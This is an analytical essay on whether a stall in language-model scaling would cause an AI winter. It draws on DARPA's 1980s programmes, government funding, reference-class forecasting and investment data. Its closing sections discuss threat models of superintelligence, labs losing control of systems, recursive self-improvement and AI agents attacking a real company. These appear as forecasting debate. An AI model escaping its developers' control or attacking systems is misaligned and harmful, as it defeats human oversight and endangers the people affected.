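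The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project, and DARPA then dropped the project's remaining milestones. It cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The vehicle had just passed its test but was still far from reaching 60 kilometres an hour.

Roland and Shiman give several other reasons for the decision. The demonstrations had pushed Martin Marietta towards safe, existing techniques, so the vehicle did little to advance research. It was also expensive, and the army had no use for it. One officer complained that something so large, slow and white would make an easy target. The navy, by contrast, tested its planning software at the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet, asked for changes, and kept using it after DARPA's work ended. Having a customer helped but did not guarantee success. The air force had also supported its pilot's assistant, but DARPA redirected the project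 towards quick results and it never entered service.

Military interest in robotic vehicles returned after a gap of about three years. DARPA started new projects after the Gulf War of 1991, and this time the army shared the cost. Carnegie Mellon University kept its own self-driving van running throughout the gap.

### Where the money went

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He thought AI needed new ideas that more money could not buy, and compared the existing approach to trying to row to the moon. His office's budget for AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell by a larger share, from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, but Schwartz increased funding for speech recognition. The popular claim that Strategic Computing stopped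 new spending on AI in 1988 therefore overstates the cut. DARPA restored much of the money for basic AI research in 1991.

Schwartz preferred parallel computers, but general budget cuts left him little money for them. The large sums came from a wider government programme in high-performance computing. A White House plan of September 1989 proposed to add $151 million in the first year and nearly $600 million a year by the fifth, on top of the almost $500 million that agencies already spent. The government was planning to more than double its spending on supercomputers and networks just after DARPA had cut its AI funding by a third.

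The new programme took over much of Strategic Computing's structure but left out AI. Its supporters again warned about Japan, this time as a threat to the American supercomputer industry. They replaced the goal of thinking machines with "grand challenges" such as weather prediction, drug design and nuclear fusion. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988 and never announced that the programme had failed. The programme's accounts closed in June 1993.

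A government's strategic interest is in a goal, and AI is only one way to reach it. As early as 1964, according to the National Research Council, the head of ARPA's computing office justified AI research as a key to better military command and control. If AI disappoints officials with such a goal, they can switch to another technology without admitting defeat. Rivalry with another country makes them likely to spend the money, though not necessarily on AI. It can even speed up the switch, since officials don't want the rival to win with a better method.

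Government interest could help AI in the long run. MITI's next programme supported neural networks two decades before they made much money, and they turned out to be the better approach. In a scaling stall, a government agency might likewise fund a successor to language models when investors were avoiding AI.

### What governments pay for now

In the 1980s governments mainly funded AI research, but today they also buy working AI systems. The American military uses Maven, a system that helps analysts find targets in images and other data. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its main Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion. That July it also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A stall would affect research funding, government purchases, chip subsidies and regulation in different ways.

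| Kind of support | Example | Amount | Probable response to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | US civilian AI research, request for fiscal year 2025 | Roughly $3 billion | Officials could move it to other technologies |
| Purchases | Pentagon agreements with four labs, 2025 | Up to $200 million each | Continues while the models are useful |
| Purchases and development | Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly continues |
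| Chip subsidies | Grants for factories under the US CHIPS Act of 2022 | $39 billion over several years | Continues, because other industries need chips |
| Chip investment | China's third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion | Continues, because China wants its own supply |
| Rules | US controls on chip exports to China | None | Could become looser or stricter |

The Pentagon's $13.4 billion is less relevant to the labs than it looks, because about $9.4 billion of it was for uncrewed aircraft, most of which do not need a better language model. The Pentagon's agreements with the labs are small for companies of their size. Even the full $200 million it could spend with Anthropic would equal only about one day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

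Purchases would therefore keep some systems in use, much as the navy kept its planning software, but would not fund a large research programme.

Public funding is far too small to replace private investment. The four largest builders of data centres plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If a stall halved that, the shortfall would be $365 billion a year, 27 times the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems. Keeping one lab's researchers at work would be much cheaper. The $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025 is about 2% of the roughly $1 trillion the Trump administration requested for defence in fiscal year 2026. The American government could afford that if it thought the work vital, so the obstacle would be political.

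### Whether a state would rescue a lab

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the financing of its data centres. A government guarantee would let lenders charge less, because taxpayers would cover the loss if OpenAI could not pay. Friar soon withdrew the word, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. In late October, though, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. Such a construction subsidy would be easier to defend in public than a bailout.

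David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and others would take the place of any that failed. This is a good argument against rescuing a single company that has made mistakes, but it is much weaker in a stall, which would reduce the prospects of all of them at once. Officials have often ruled out rescues in good times and changed their minds in a crisis, so his statement is poor evidence of what a government would do in a stall.

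Chipmakers have better prospects of a government rescue than AI labs do. In the 1980s Congress supported Sematech, a research consortium of American chip manufacturers that were losing to Japanese competitors, but the government did not rescue Symbolics or the expert-system vendors. DARPA bought many parallel computers from a start-up called Thinking Machines and placed them with researchers. By 1993 critics were accusing the agency of favouritism, and the official behind the purchases lost his post. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

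The American government has since become much more willing to own parts of companies. In 1990 the administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, after the agency put $4 million into a small chip company, because the investment looked like the government picking winners. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants the government had already awarded, so the deal was only partly a rescue. Intel also owns factories that would take many years to replace, whereas a lab's main assets are its staff and its models. If a lab failed, the government could keep the models it relied on by helping a larger company buy them, without preserving the research programme.

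Voters would also make a rescue difficult. In November 2026 some of them backed local bans on data centres, and candidates of both parties campaigned on the jobs that AI might destroy. A politician who then spent billions to save an AI company would need a strong justification. Competition with China would be one if Chinese labs were still improving, but in a worldwide stall they would have stalled too.

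### How governments could make a stall longer

Strategic Computing also had opponents. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of researchers worried about nuclear war, accused DARPA of building "killer robots". According to Roland and Shiman, the accusation only improved the programme's standing at the Pentagon. Today's opponents include members of Congress who want to ban some kinds of AI research.

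Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes strict legislation more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

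A stall would weaken the case for such laws, because their supporters fear rapid progress, but a law passed before the stall could still hinder research. If Congress passed a ban in 2027, while models were still improving, and scaling stalled in 2029, researchers would have to look for a new method under rules written for the old one. If a new method worked well enough, it might be illegal to test at scale. A ban on recursive self-improvement could also stop labs from using AI agents in the search, depending on how broadly it defined the term. People who think superintelligence would be catastrophic would count any resulting delay as a benefit.

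Trade restrictions could slow the spread of a new method between countries. China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so people abroad could keep using the Chinese open-weight models they have downloaded. It also promises simpler licences for open-source exports. But a Chinese lab that discovered a successor to language models might need official permission before sharing the method abroad, and officials who thought it gave China an advantage would have reason to refuse.

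A stall could lead the United States to loosen or tighten its export controls on chips. With fewer customers at home, chipmakers would press harder for permission to sell to China. They succeeded in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there in return for a quarter of the revenue. Security officials might instead tighten the controls, on the theory that whoever had the most computing power would find the next method first.

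A cut in funding is easier to reverse than a ban. DARPA restored much of its funding for basic AI research within about three years, and it could do that alone in an ordinary budget. Repealing a law takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. If a ban covered the most promising new method, American research on it could remain blocked for years after investors were willing to fund it again.

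## How much the earlier winters should count as evidence

Forecasters can predict how today's AI industry would react to a stall by examining customers, open weights, researchers, chips and governments. They can also set those details aside and ask how often earlier booms, their reference class, ended in a winter. The reference class makes a winter look fairly likely, while the details suggest a milder setback, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight the past cases deserve.

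### Past cases and present causes

The best argument for starting from past cases is that people who reasoned from details have been wrong before. The members of the 1984 AAAI panel knew their industry well. Since the Lighthill report of 1973, AI had gained paying customers, a system that was saving DEC money, better computers, more researchers and governments worried about Japan. Anyone who thought a new winter unlikely in 1984 could have cited all five changes, but one started about three years later.

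Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025) describes an October 2025 panel of AI founders that included Jerry Kaplan, who co-founded Teknowledge, one of the expert-system vendors that failed. Asked whether this boom was different, Kaplan replied, "It's different just like last time." He expects the bubble to burst, with dire consequences for all of society. Adam Cheyer, a co-founder of Siri, and Daniela Rus, who runs MIT's AI laboratory, were more hopeful. Cheyer cited AI's progress on old mathematical problems and on protein folding, and Rus expected a flurry of new economic activity. They could be right about what AI can do even if the bubble bursts.

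Kaplan also thinks expert systems collapsed because the technology could not do what its sellers promised. If so, the winter had a specific cause, and we can check whether that cause is present today. This is the best argument for starting from causes, since the earlier winters are weaker evidence of another one if their cause has been removed. Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, reasoned similarly in 2023 when he wrote that he thought investors would have kept putting substantial money into AI during the earlier winters, even in a recession, if the systems had produced good results.

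The cause of a winter is much easier to identify afterwards. In 1984 some panellists worried about big business and others about DARPA's promises, but nobody singled out cheap Unix workstations as a threat. People who want reassurance also tend to list the differences from the 1980s that suggest a stall would be milder now. Debt-financed data centres are another difference, and they would make a stall worse.

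### What two winters can establish

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a few past cases into a probability. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, then

chance of it next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the cases, every underlying rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In effect, it adds two imaginary booms to the record, one that ended in a winter and one that did not. With two winters in two booms, the estimate is therefore 3/4. If Haigh is right that there was no winter in the 1970s, the estimate also depends on whether the enthusiasm of the 1960s was a boom.

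| How to count the earlier booms | Winters | Booms | Chance of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ended in a winter | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Only the 1980s had a boom | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Both were booms, but only the second ended in a winter | 1 | 2 | 50% |

With no cases, the rule gives 50%, so seventy years of AI history raise the estimate by at most 25 percentage points. The estimate is also very uncertain. Under the rule's own assumptions, two winters in two booms give a 90% probability that the true rate is between 37% and 98%. For one winter in one boom, the range is 22% to 97%.

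The rule also doesn't predict how bad a winter would be. The last one lasted from seven to about twenty-five years, depending on the measure.

### Counting related differences once

Differences between then and now should lower the estimated chance of a winter, but it is easy to lower it too far. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. If AI has a feature that is twice as common in industries heading for a mild setback as in those heading for a winter, observing that feature halves the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance.

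The six differences examined here are product revenue, deployed systems, open-weight models, the workforce, hardware and state interest. If each independently halved the odds of a winter, the odds would fall to 3 × (1/2)⁶, or 3 to 64, which is about a 4% chance. But the six may all exist only because AI has paying customers, who pay the researchers, keep the deployed systems running and fill the data centres. If so, they count as one piece of evidence, which halves the odds once, to 1.5 to 1, and leaves a 60% chance of a winter.

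| Independent differences that each halve the odds | Chance of a winter |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One | 60% |
| Two | 43% |
| Three | 27% |
| Six | 4% |

The same mistake would have produced a badly wrong forecast in 1984, before the second winter. Someone who counted one winter after one boom would have started from odds of 2 to 1 in favor of another. Halving those odds for each of the five changes since 1973 would have given odds of 1 to 16, or a chance of about 6%.

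Today's six differences partly overlap. If every customer left, salaries and new chip orders would end, but downloaded weights would survive, and so would installed chips for several years. Government purchases are partly another kind of revenue. Counting two or three independent differences therefore seems fairer than counting one or six. If the debt behind the data centres doubles the odds, it cancels one of them. Halving the odds for each difference is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much any of them matters.

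### Booms in other technologies

A larger set of past booms gives a more precise estimate of how often they end in a bust. Warren and Gildea report that, among nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, William Gildea found some 200 booms that needed a physical build-out. About three in four ended in a bust, including those of British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Nvidia's 47.5% fall in the autumn of 2026 is already close to that.

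Laplace's rule gives 75% again for 150 busts in 200 booms, but the 90% range is now only about 70% to 80%. This precision is useful only if AI is a typical build-out boom and the list is fair. Booms that ended spectacularly leave more records than booms that faded, so a list reaching back three centuries probably contains too many busts. The rate also depends on how far prices have to fall to count as a bust.

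*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Marketing Science, 2018) tested the share prices of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in 73% of cases. Bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical or attracted more public attention at launch, and AI would rank high on both. The similarity to Gildea's rate is partly a coincidence, because Gildea counted busts among booms already under way, whereas the paper counted bubbles among important innovations, some of which never set off a boom.

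Counting bubbles does not show what causes them. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compare the usual approach, which looks only at technologies that had bubbles, to studying the diets of champion racehorses without checking what the losers ate. They therefore examined 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970 whether or not speculation had followed, including the laser and polyester, which set off no boom and bust. Bubbles were more likely when nobody knew who would profit from a technology, when investors could buy shares in companies devoted to it, when a persuasive story led investors to similar beliefs, and when many of them were inexperienced. Goldfarb and Kirsch then tested these four conditions on 30 later technologies. This is a good compromise between counting cases and reasoning from causes, because it tests a causal explanation on cases that were not used to develop it.

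AI meets at least some of the conditions. Investors still disagree about whether labs, chipmakers or cloud companies will keep the profits, and since Anthropic's listing they can buy shares in a company that does little except language models. Warren and Gildea say AI resembles past busts in having such shares and in drawing outside money that is mostly debt. They also note that companies in past busts built ahead of paying customers, which AI companies so far have not done. A stall would remove much of that difference, because the companies have committed to data centres that only far higher revenue could pay for.

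Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, compares AI with canals, railways, electrification and optical fibre, all of which attracted more capital than was justified. But Kedrosky thinks the present boom is unusual because government policy, technology, property and credit are all driving it at once, which perhaps makes only the railways comparable. The basic problem with reference classes here is that there are hundreds of loosely similar booms but perhaps only one or two close matches.

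### Where the money went after disappointments in AI

The 914 companies in Huxiu's study belong to fifteen successive waves of enthusiasm since 1956, from expert systems to humanoid robots. Funding often collapsed in a single subfield. A subfield's annual funding more than halved in 14 of the 84 cases where it could be compared with the year before. Funding for computer vision fell 67% in the two years after its 2020 peak, and funding for medical AI fell 75% after 2021. Funding for self-driving vehicles fell 85%, from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023.

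As the older subfields of AI shrank, investors mostly moved their money to other kinds of AI. Frontier labs raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023. Huxiu concludes that the late 1980s were the only true winter, and that capital has never left AI as a whole since.

Huxiu takes its figures for total private investment from Stanford HAI's AI Index. They match the original, but this only shows that Huxiu copied them correctly. The AI Index also includes a broader series that adds acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings. Both series are in billions of dollars.

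| Year | Private investment | All corporate investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 |

If AI winters were defined by funding alone, 2021 to 2023 would come close to counting as one. Private investment fell 28% over that period and passed its old peak in 2024, while the broader total fell 44% and took until 2025 to recover. Huxiu says private investment halved within a single year. Neither total fell that fast, but a 44% fall over two years is still substantial. Huxiu blames the fall in private investment on higher interest rates and a slump in technology shares. Hardly anyone remembers the period as a winter, because ChatGPT came out in the middle of it and interest in AI soared.

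The evidence that investors move between kinds of AI is good for roughly the last decade and weak before that. The AI Index figures begin in 2013, so they don't cover the years between the expert-systems bust and the revival of neural networks. Huxiu's database contains only 25 companies that closed, were sold or otherwise exited before 2009. It also draws on industry rankings, stock-exchange listings and lists of failed start-ups, where small, forgotten companies are less likely to appear. Perhaps the main reason money did not leave AI in the 1990s is that so little was left.

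Investors can move their money to another subfield only if one is ready for it. In the first eleven months of 2026, frontier labs raised $294 billion, while self-driving vehicles, AI chips and drug discovery together raised $43 billion. If a stall cut the labs' funding by 80%, they would lose about $235 billion. Doubling the funding for the other three would replace less than a fifth of that, and investors would probably be less eager to fund AI chips if language models had stopped improving. AI's share of American venture capital also rose from 35% in 2021 to 83% in 2026. The pattern that protected AI in 2022 might therefore fail in a stall.

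### Forecasts and how they have fared

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, funding disappears and researchers avoid the term AI in their proposals, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and the technology becomes one component among others. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

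Senator thinks, and admits to hoping, that a slow deflation is by far the most likely outcome. In 1984, John McDermott expected much the same for expert systems. Senator was writing shortly after the release of GPT-5, and the growth in METR's time horizons since then has made an explosion more plausible. A long stall would count against an explosion and leave disillusionment and realism as the main possibilities, unless today's models turned out to be enough to transform the economy. Senator also mentions that a winter could come without a stall if companies racing one another deployed AI carelessly and caused a disaster, which could lead to strict regulation and a loss of funding.

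In the spring of 2023, Grunewald put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. He considered this definition generous to people who expected a winter, because investment could halve without much else going wrong. The AI Index figures show he was right. When he wrote, investment was on its way to falling 44% from its 2021 peak, and a slightly deeper fall would have met his definition in the year after ChatGPT's release. Halving 2025 investment would leave $291 billion, more than was invested in 2024.

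His forecast has held so far, with about four years left. He was right that people would pay for systems like ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI reportedly expected revenue of $1 billion in 2024, and it earned about $3.7 billion. He was less accurate in expecting such products to make a profit within a year or two. He also used self-driving cars to argue that investment in a disappointing technology may level off rather than fall. He saw little sign of a decline, but Huxiu's data show that investment was falling sharply that year. It has since recovered quickly, reaching $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Self-driving cars therefore had a deep setback that lasted about five years.

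Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has been predicting a financial collapse for years. Marcus (2024), in *First sign of GenAI Winter?*, pointed to a drop in generative AI seed funding, the first money a start-up raises. The drop proved a poor signal, since private investment in generative AI more than tripled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

Marcus's reasons have held up better than his timing. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls warning in 2023 that because all the labs were using similar methods and data, OpenAI would lose its lead, prices would fall and profits would be hard to make. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in estimated revenue but made an operating profit in only one of the first three quarters of 2026. Price cuts have cost Anthropic little so far, though a stall could change that.

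On 16 November 2026, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man?* that the bubble seemed to have finally popped. He noted that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since he called "peak bubble" in September 2025, and said Nvidia would probably stop financing so many of its own customers. Three days later, Anthropic went public and ended the day worth roughly $1.76 trillion, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). The bubble in chip and data-centre shares may well have popped in November, but funding for the strongest labs had not dried up.

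Traders on betting markets did not foresee the fall in chip shares. On 10 October, those on Polymarket, a betting site, gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026). *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) reports that the main index of American chip shares fell 12.25% on 5 November, its worst day since March 2020. That left it more than a third below its June peak. Whether such a fall counts as a burst depends on the terms of the bet, and events with a 6% chance sometimes happen.

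Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission until January 2025, expects a downturn to begin before the 2028 presidential election but is unsure how severe it will be. Wilkins (2026), in *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*, quotes him comparing AI with electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, when investors paid for infrastructure long before it produced revenue. None of these forecasters estimates the chance of a winter if scaling stalls. If a stall makes a winter more likely, that chance must be higher than the overall chance of a winter.

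### Whether progress returns with the money

Nearly all this evidence is about investors, and a technology can advance while its investors are losing money. The Nasdaq fell about 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. Adjusted for inflation, it did not return to its peak until January 2018, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. By then most people in rich countries were using the internet every day. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* found that shareholders who held their shares from the start of a bubble to its end earned higher returns than normal, though people who bought near the peak would have done much worse.

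A mania may even help a technology. Morck, an economist at the University of Alberta, argues that economies usually invest too little in innovation because inventors receive only part of the benefit. A rush of overconfident investors can make up some of the shortfall, so the economy may gain even though many of them lose money.

But a crash can also delay a technology. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe the introduction of Charles Brush's electric arc lamps in Cleveland and London. In Cleveland, a small circle of wealthy businessmen financed the lamps and mostly kept their shares. In London, anyone could speculate in lighting companies on the stock exchange, and a bubble formed and burst in 1882. Parliament then passed a restrictive law with the gas companies' support, and London went without electric light well into the 1890s, while New York and Paris had it. The lamps worked equally well in all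 these cities. If a crash in AI led to a similar law, progress could stop for reasons unrelated to scaling.

Railways, arc lamps and optical fibre already worked when their bubbles burst. Their owners could wait for more customers or sell to someone willing to wait. In a scaling stall, researchers would have to discover a better method, and the history of railway shares doesn't show how long that takes. Gildea's rate is therefore good evidence that AI investors will lose money at some point, but it is almost no help in estimating how long a stall would last.

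Self-driving cars are a closer match, because they needed technical improvement as well as money. Between 2016 and 2021, 35 companies in Huxiu's sample raised funds for them, and the largest recipient, Cruise, got 23% of the total. When investors returned in 2024 to 2026, 68% of the money went to Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Waymo had kept working between the two periods and had a service that carried paying passengers. That progress seems to have brought investors back. One rich owner's continued support was enough to sustain the work, although Waymo was improving an existing system and did not have to find a replacement.

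People who sell AI have a poor record of predicting technical progress. Huxiu collected 239 public promises with target dates, the earliest from 1958, and reports outcomes for 124 of them. Only 13 came true on time, and 89 remain unfulfilled. Those 89 have already taken a median of 3.7 times as long as promised. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, and 95 concerned self-driving vehicles, so the figures reflect optimism about cars more than about AI in general.

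Independent forecasters have done better on language models. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* largely came true, including that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents. Its predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo credits this kind of success largely to taking trends in computing and capability seriously. In a stall, those trends would flatten, and forecasters would have to guess when someone will find a new method. AI's history offers little guidance, since statistical methods took over language research within a few years, while neural networks took 26 years.

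## What the length of a stall means for arguments about AI catastrophe

Whether a new method takes three years or twenty-six also matters to people who fear that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many of them expect continued scaling to produce superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it. A scaling stall would postpone this danger until researchers found another way to build superintelligence, but it would not make superintelligence any easier to control.

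Sceptics expect a very long wait for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport says that it may be impossible and that, if possible, it is many technical innovations away. Others think researchers could find a replacement for scaling within months, in which case a stall would hardly change the risk of catastrophe.

### Limits on chips, money and researchers

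Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument for a long delay, though he did not expect one. His 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do almost any job done at a computer, by 2027. In an addendum, he considered what would follow if the forecast were wrong. Because nobody knows how much "effective compute" (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) AGI requires, he spread his uncertainty over powers of ten of effective compute rather than over years. He expected labs to gain about ten powers of ten this decade, whereas Moore's law, the long-running improvement in ordinary chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best.

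Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point over the next fifteen powers of ten. Labs that covered ten of them in a decade would have a 67% chance of reaching AGI in that time. If they then slowed to 1.25 per decade, the remaining five would take forty years. Aschenbrenner expected a "slow slog" of this kind after the early 2030s, because by then companies would be spending about as much as they could afford, chip designers would have finished adapting chips to AI, and most of the best scientists would already work in the field.

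*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated in autumn 2026), makes a more detailed version of this argument. AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced production capacity. That share can double only once more, after which growth will depend on new factories and on lithography machines from a single company, ASML. This could limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, the computation available for AI would grow by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year (1.2 × 1.3), compared with three to five recently. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew much more slowly. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and March 2025, a rate no field can sustain for long.

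Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple rule for the effect on METR's time horizon:

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of computation

In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also use computation. Slower growth in computation therefore slows algorithmic progress too. They checked part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. The horizon rose with training computation at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off slightly among the largest models.

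They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

These dates are somewhat out of date because they assume that the horizon doubles every seven months, and METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. In the years the model was fitted to, computation and the horizon grew at about the same rate. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so for that pattern to continue, labs' research computing would also have to grow about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Even allowing for falling chip prices, that is well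 short of tenfold, so something besides computation has probably helped. If the rule still roughly holds, a fall in computation growth from threefold a year to about 1.5-fold would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to nine or ten, and the horizon would still more than double every year.

A shortage of training text could cause a scaling stall, whereas slower growth in computation would only slow progress. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained in 2026 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations might need 400 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023. But developers can train on the same text several times without much loss, and reinforcement learning needs less text, so the supply of text is not an absolute limit.

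Epoch AI published differing forecasts of scaling in 2025. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted a slowdown soon, because larger data centres take longer to plan and build and investors will want to see returns between expansions. *AI 2030* expected computation, investment, data, hardware and energy to keep growing exponentially until 2030.

Limits on chips and staff would still matter in a true stall, because researchers would need both to find a new method. 80,000 Hours observes that a new source of progress, such as reasoning models, has appeared every year or two, and a more fundamental advance about every ten years. It expects this to continue as long as computing power and research talent keep growing. Both could shrink after a stall and a crash, so the pace of discovery during the boom is weak evidence of how quickly researchers would find a new method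 afterward.

### Whether another method could arrive quickly

Scott Alexander disputes that needing a new method would put AGI far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), from his blog, uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form,

chance of waiting more than t years = T / (T + t)

Here T is the time since the last advance of the same size. The table shows how long the next one would take.

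| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, 9 years ago | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 16 years ago | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column, which gives a one-in-four chance of a new method by the late 2020s or early 2030s. The same rule gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. He thinks the rule overestimates the wait, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI will soon help them. A new method would also spread faster than the transformer did. The five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were mostly spent scaling up, which companies have now done.

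He goes further and predicts that a stall in scaling would bring only "a few months of confusion" while labs try ideas they already have. Under Lindy's law, an advance as big as the transformer has only about a 5% chance of arriving within six months. His prediction therefore depends on one of the labs' existing ideas being good enough to end the stall, and nobody has tested those ideas at scale.

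Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks the risk of AI catastrophe doesn't depend on language models. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that language models will never become AI that radically changes the world, but that another kind of AI eventually will. In a June 2026 update, he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs improve every year but still won't take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more.

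Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that researchers will find a learning method comparable to the human brain's in 5 to 25 years. His main evidence that such a method exists is the brain itself, which can learn to speak, do science and run companies, and whose design must be simple enough for the genome to encode. He expects the method to look unimportant until at most two years before it reaches superintelligence. Getting from that point to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of work, and training a human-level system might need only about one gaming graphics card. He therefore expects a fairly long wait that ends with almost no warning.

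Some commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* question whether a stall would end this abruptly. One argues that weaker versions of the method would come first, that developers would combine them with language models, and that early versions would need far more computation than later ones. Chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. Another commenter adds that evolution built the brain in small steps that were each useful, so partial copies should be useful too. A third answers that someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

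The brain shows that a better method exists, but not that anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes also keeps some of his reasons for doubting language models private, in case they help someone build dangerous AI, so outsiders cannot check them. He cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, to show that an answer can be simple in hindsight and still elude people for a long time. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled it. This weakens the comparison and counts against his view that language models will be no more than a convenience in the search for a new method, although a proof is easier to check than an idea about how machines should learn.

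### Dangers during a stall

A stall would reduce the dangers that depend on rapid improvement. New models would no longer have abilities their developers had not expected, and a lab would be much less likely to lose control of a system far more capable than its staff. Recursive self-improvement would also become less likely, but it would remain possible because existing agents could still help with AI research.

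During a stall, criminals and hostile governments could keep using the models they have, including downloaded open-weight ones. The Hugging Face break-in showed that agents can already attack a real company. But defenders could use the same models to look for flaws in their own software, and attackers would not get better models every few months. The danger from hacking might therefore fall for systems whose owners update them promptly and rise for those that are rarely updated, such as old industrial equipment.

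Companies and governments would also keep giving AI more work. *Slopworld 2035* tells a story in which AI less capable than people still ruins humanity, through hype, overconfidence and greed. A stall should make such overreliance less likely, because people would have time to learn what the models do badly. But it could also tempt vendors who had promised better models to sell the existing ones for jobs those models cannot do.

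### Whether safety research would benefit

In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald (2023) wrote that he would be relieved if scaling stalled, because humanity seemed completely unprepared for AI that could transform the world. He also expected to lose his job in AI governance if a winter came, since there would be little AI left to govern. A reader called titotal replied that an "AI autumn" was more likely, in which advances slowed but investment held steady and many people kept using AI for what it did well. Regulators and safety researchers would still have plenty to do in an autumn, so Grunewald's job would be in danger only if a stall also drove away customers and investors.

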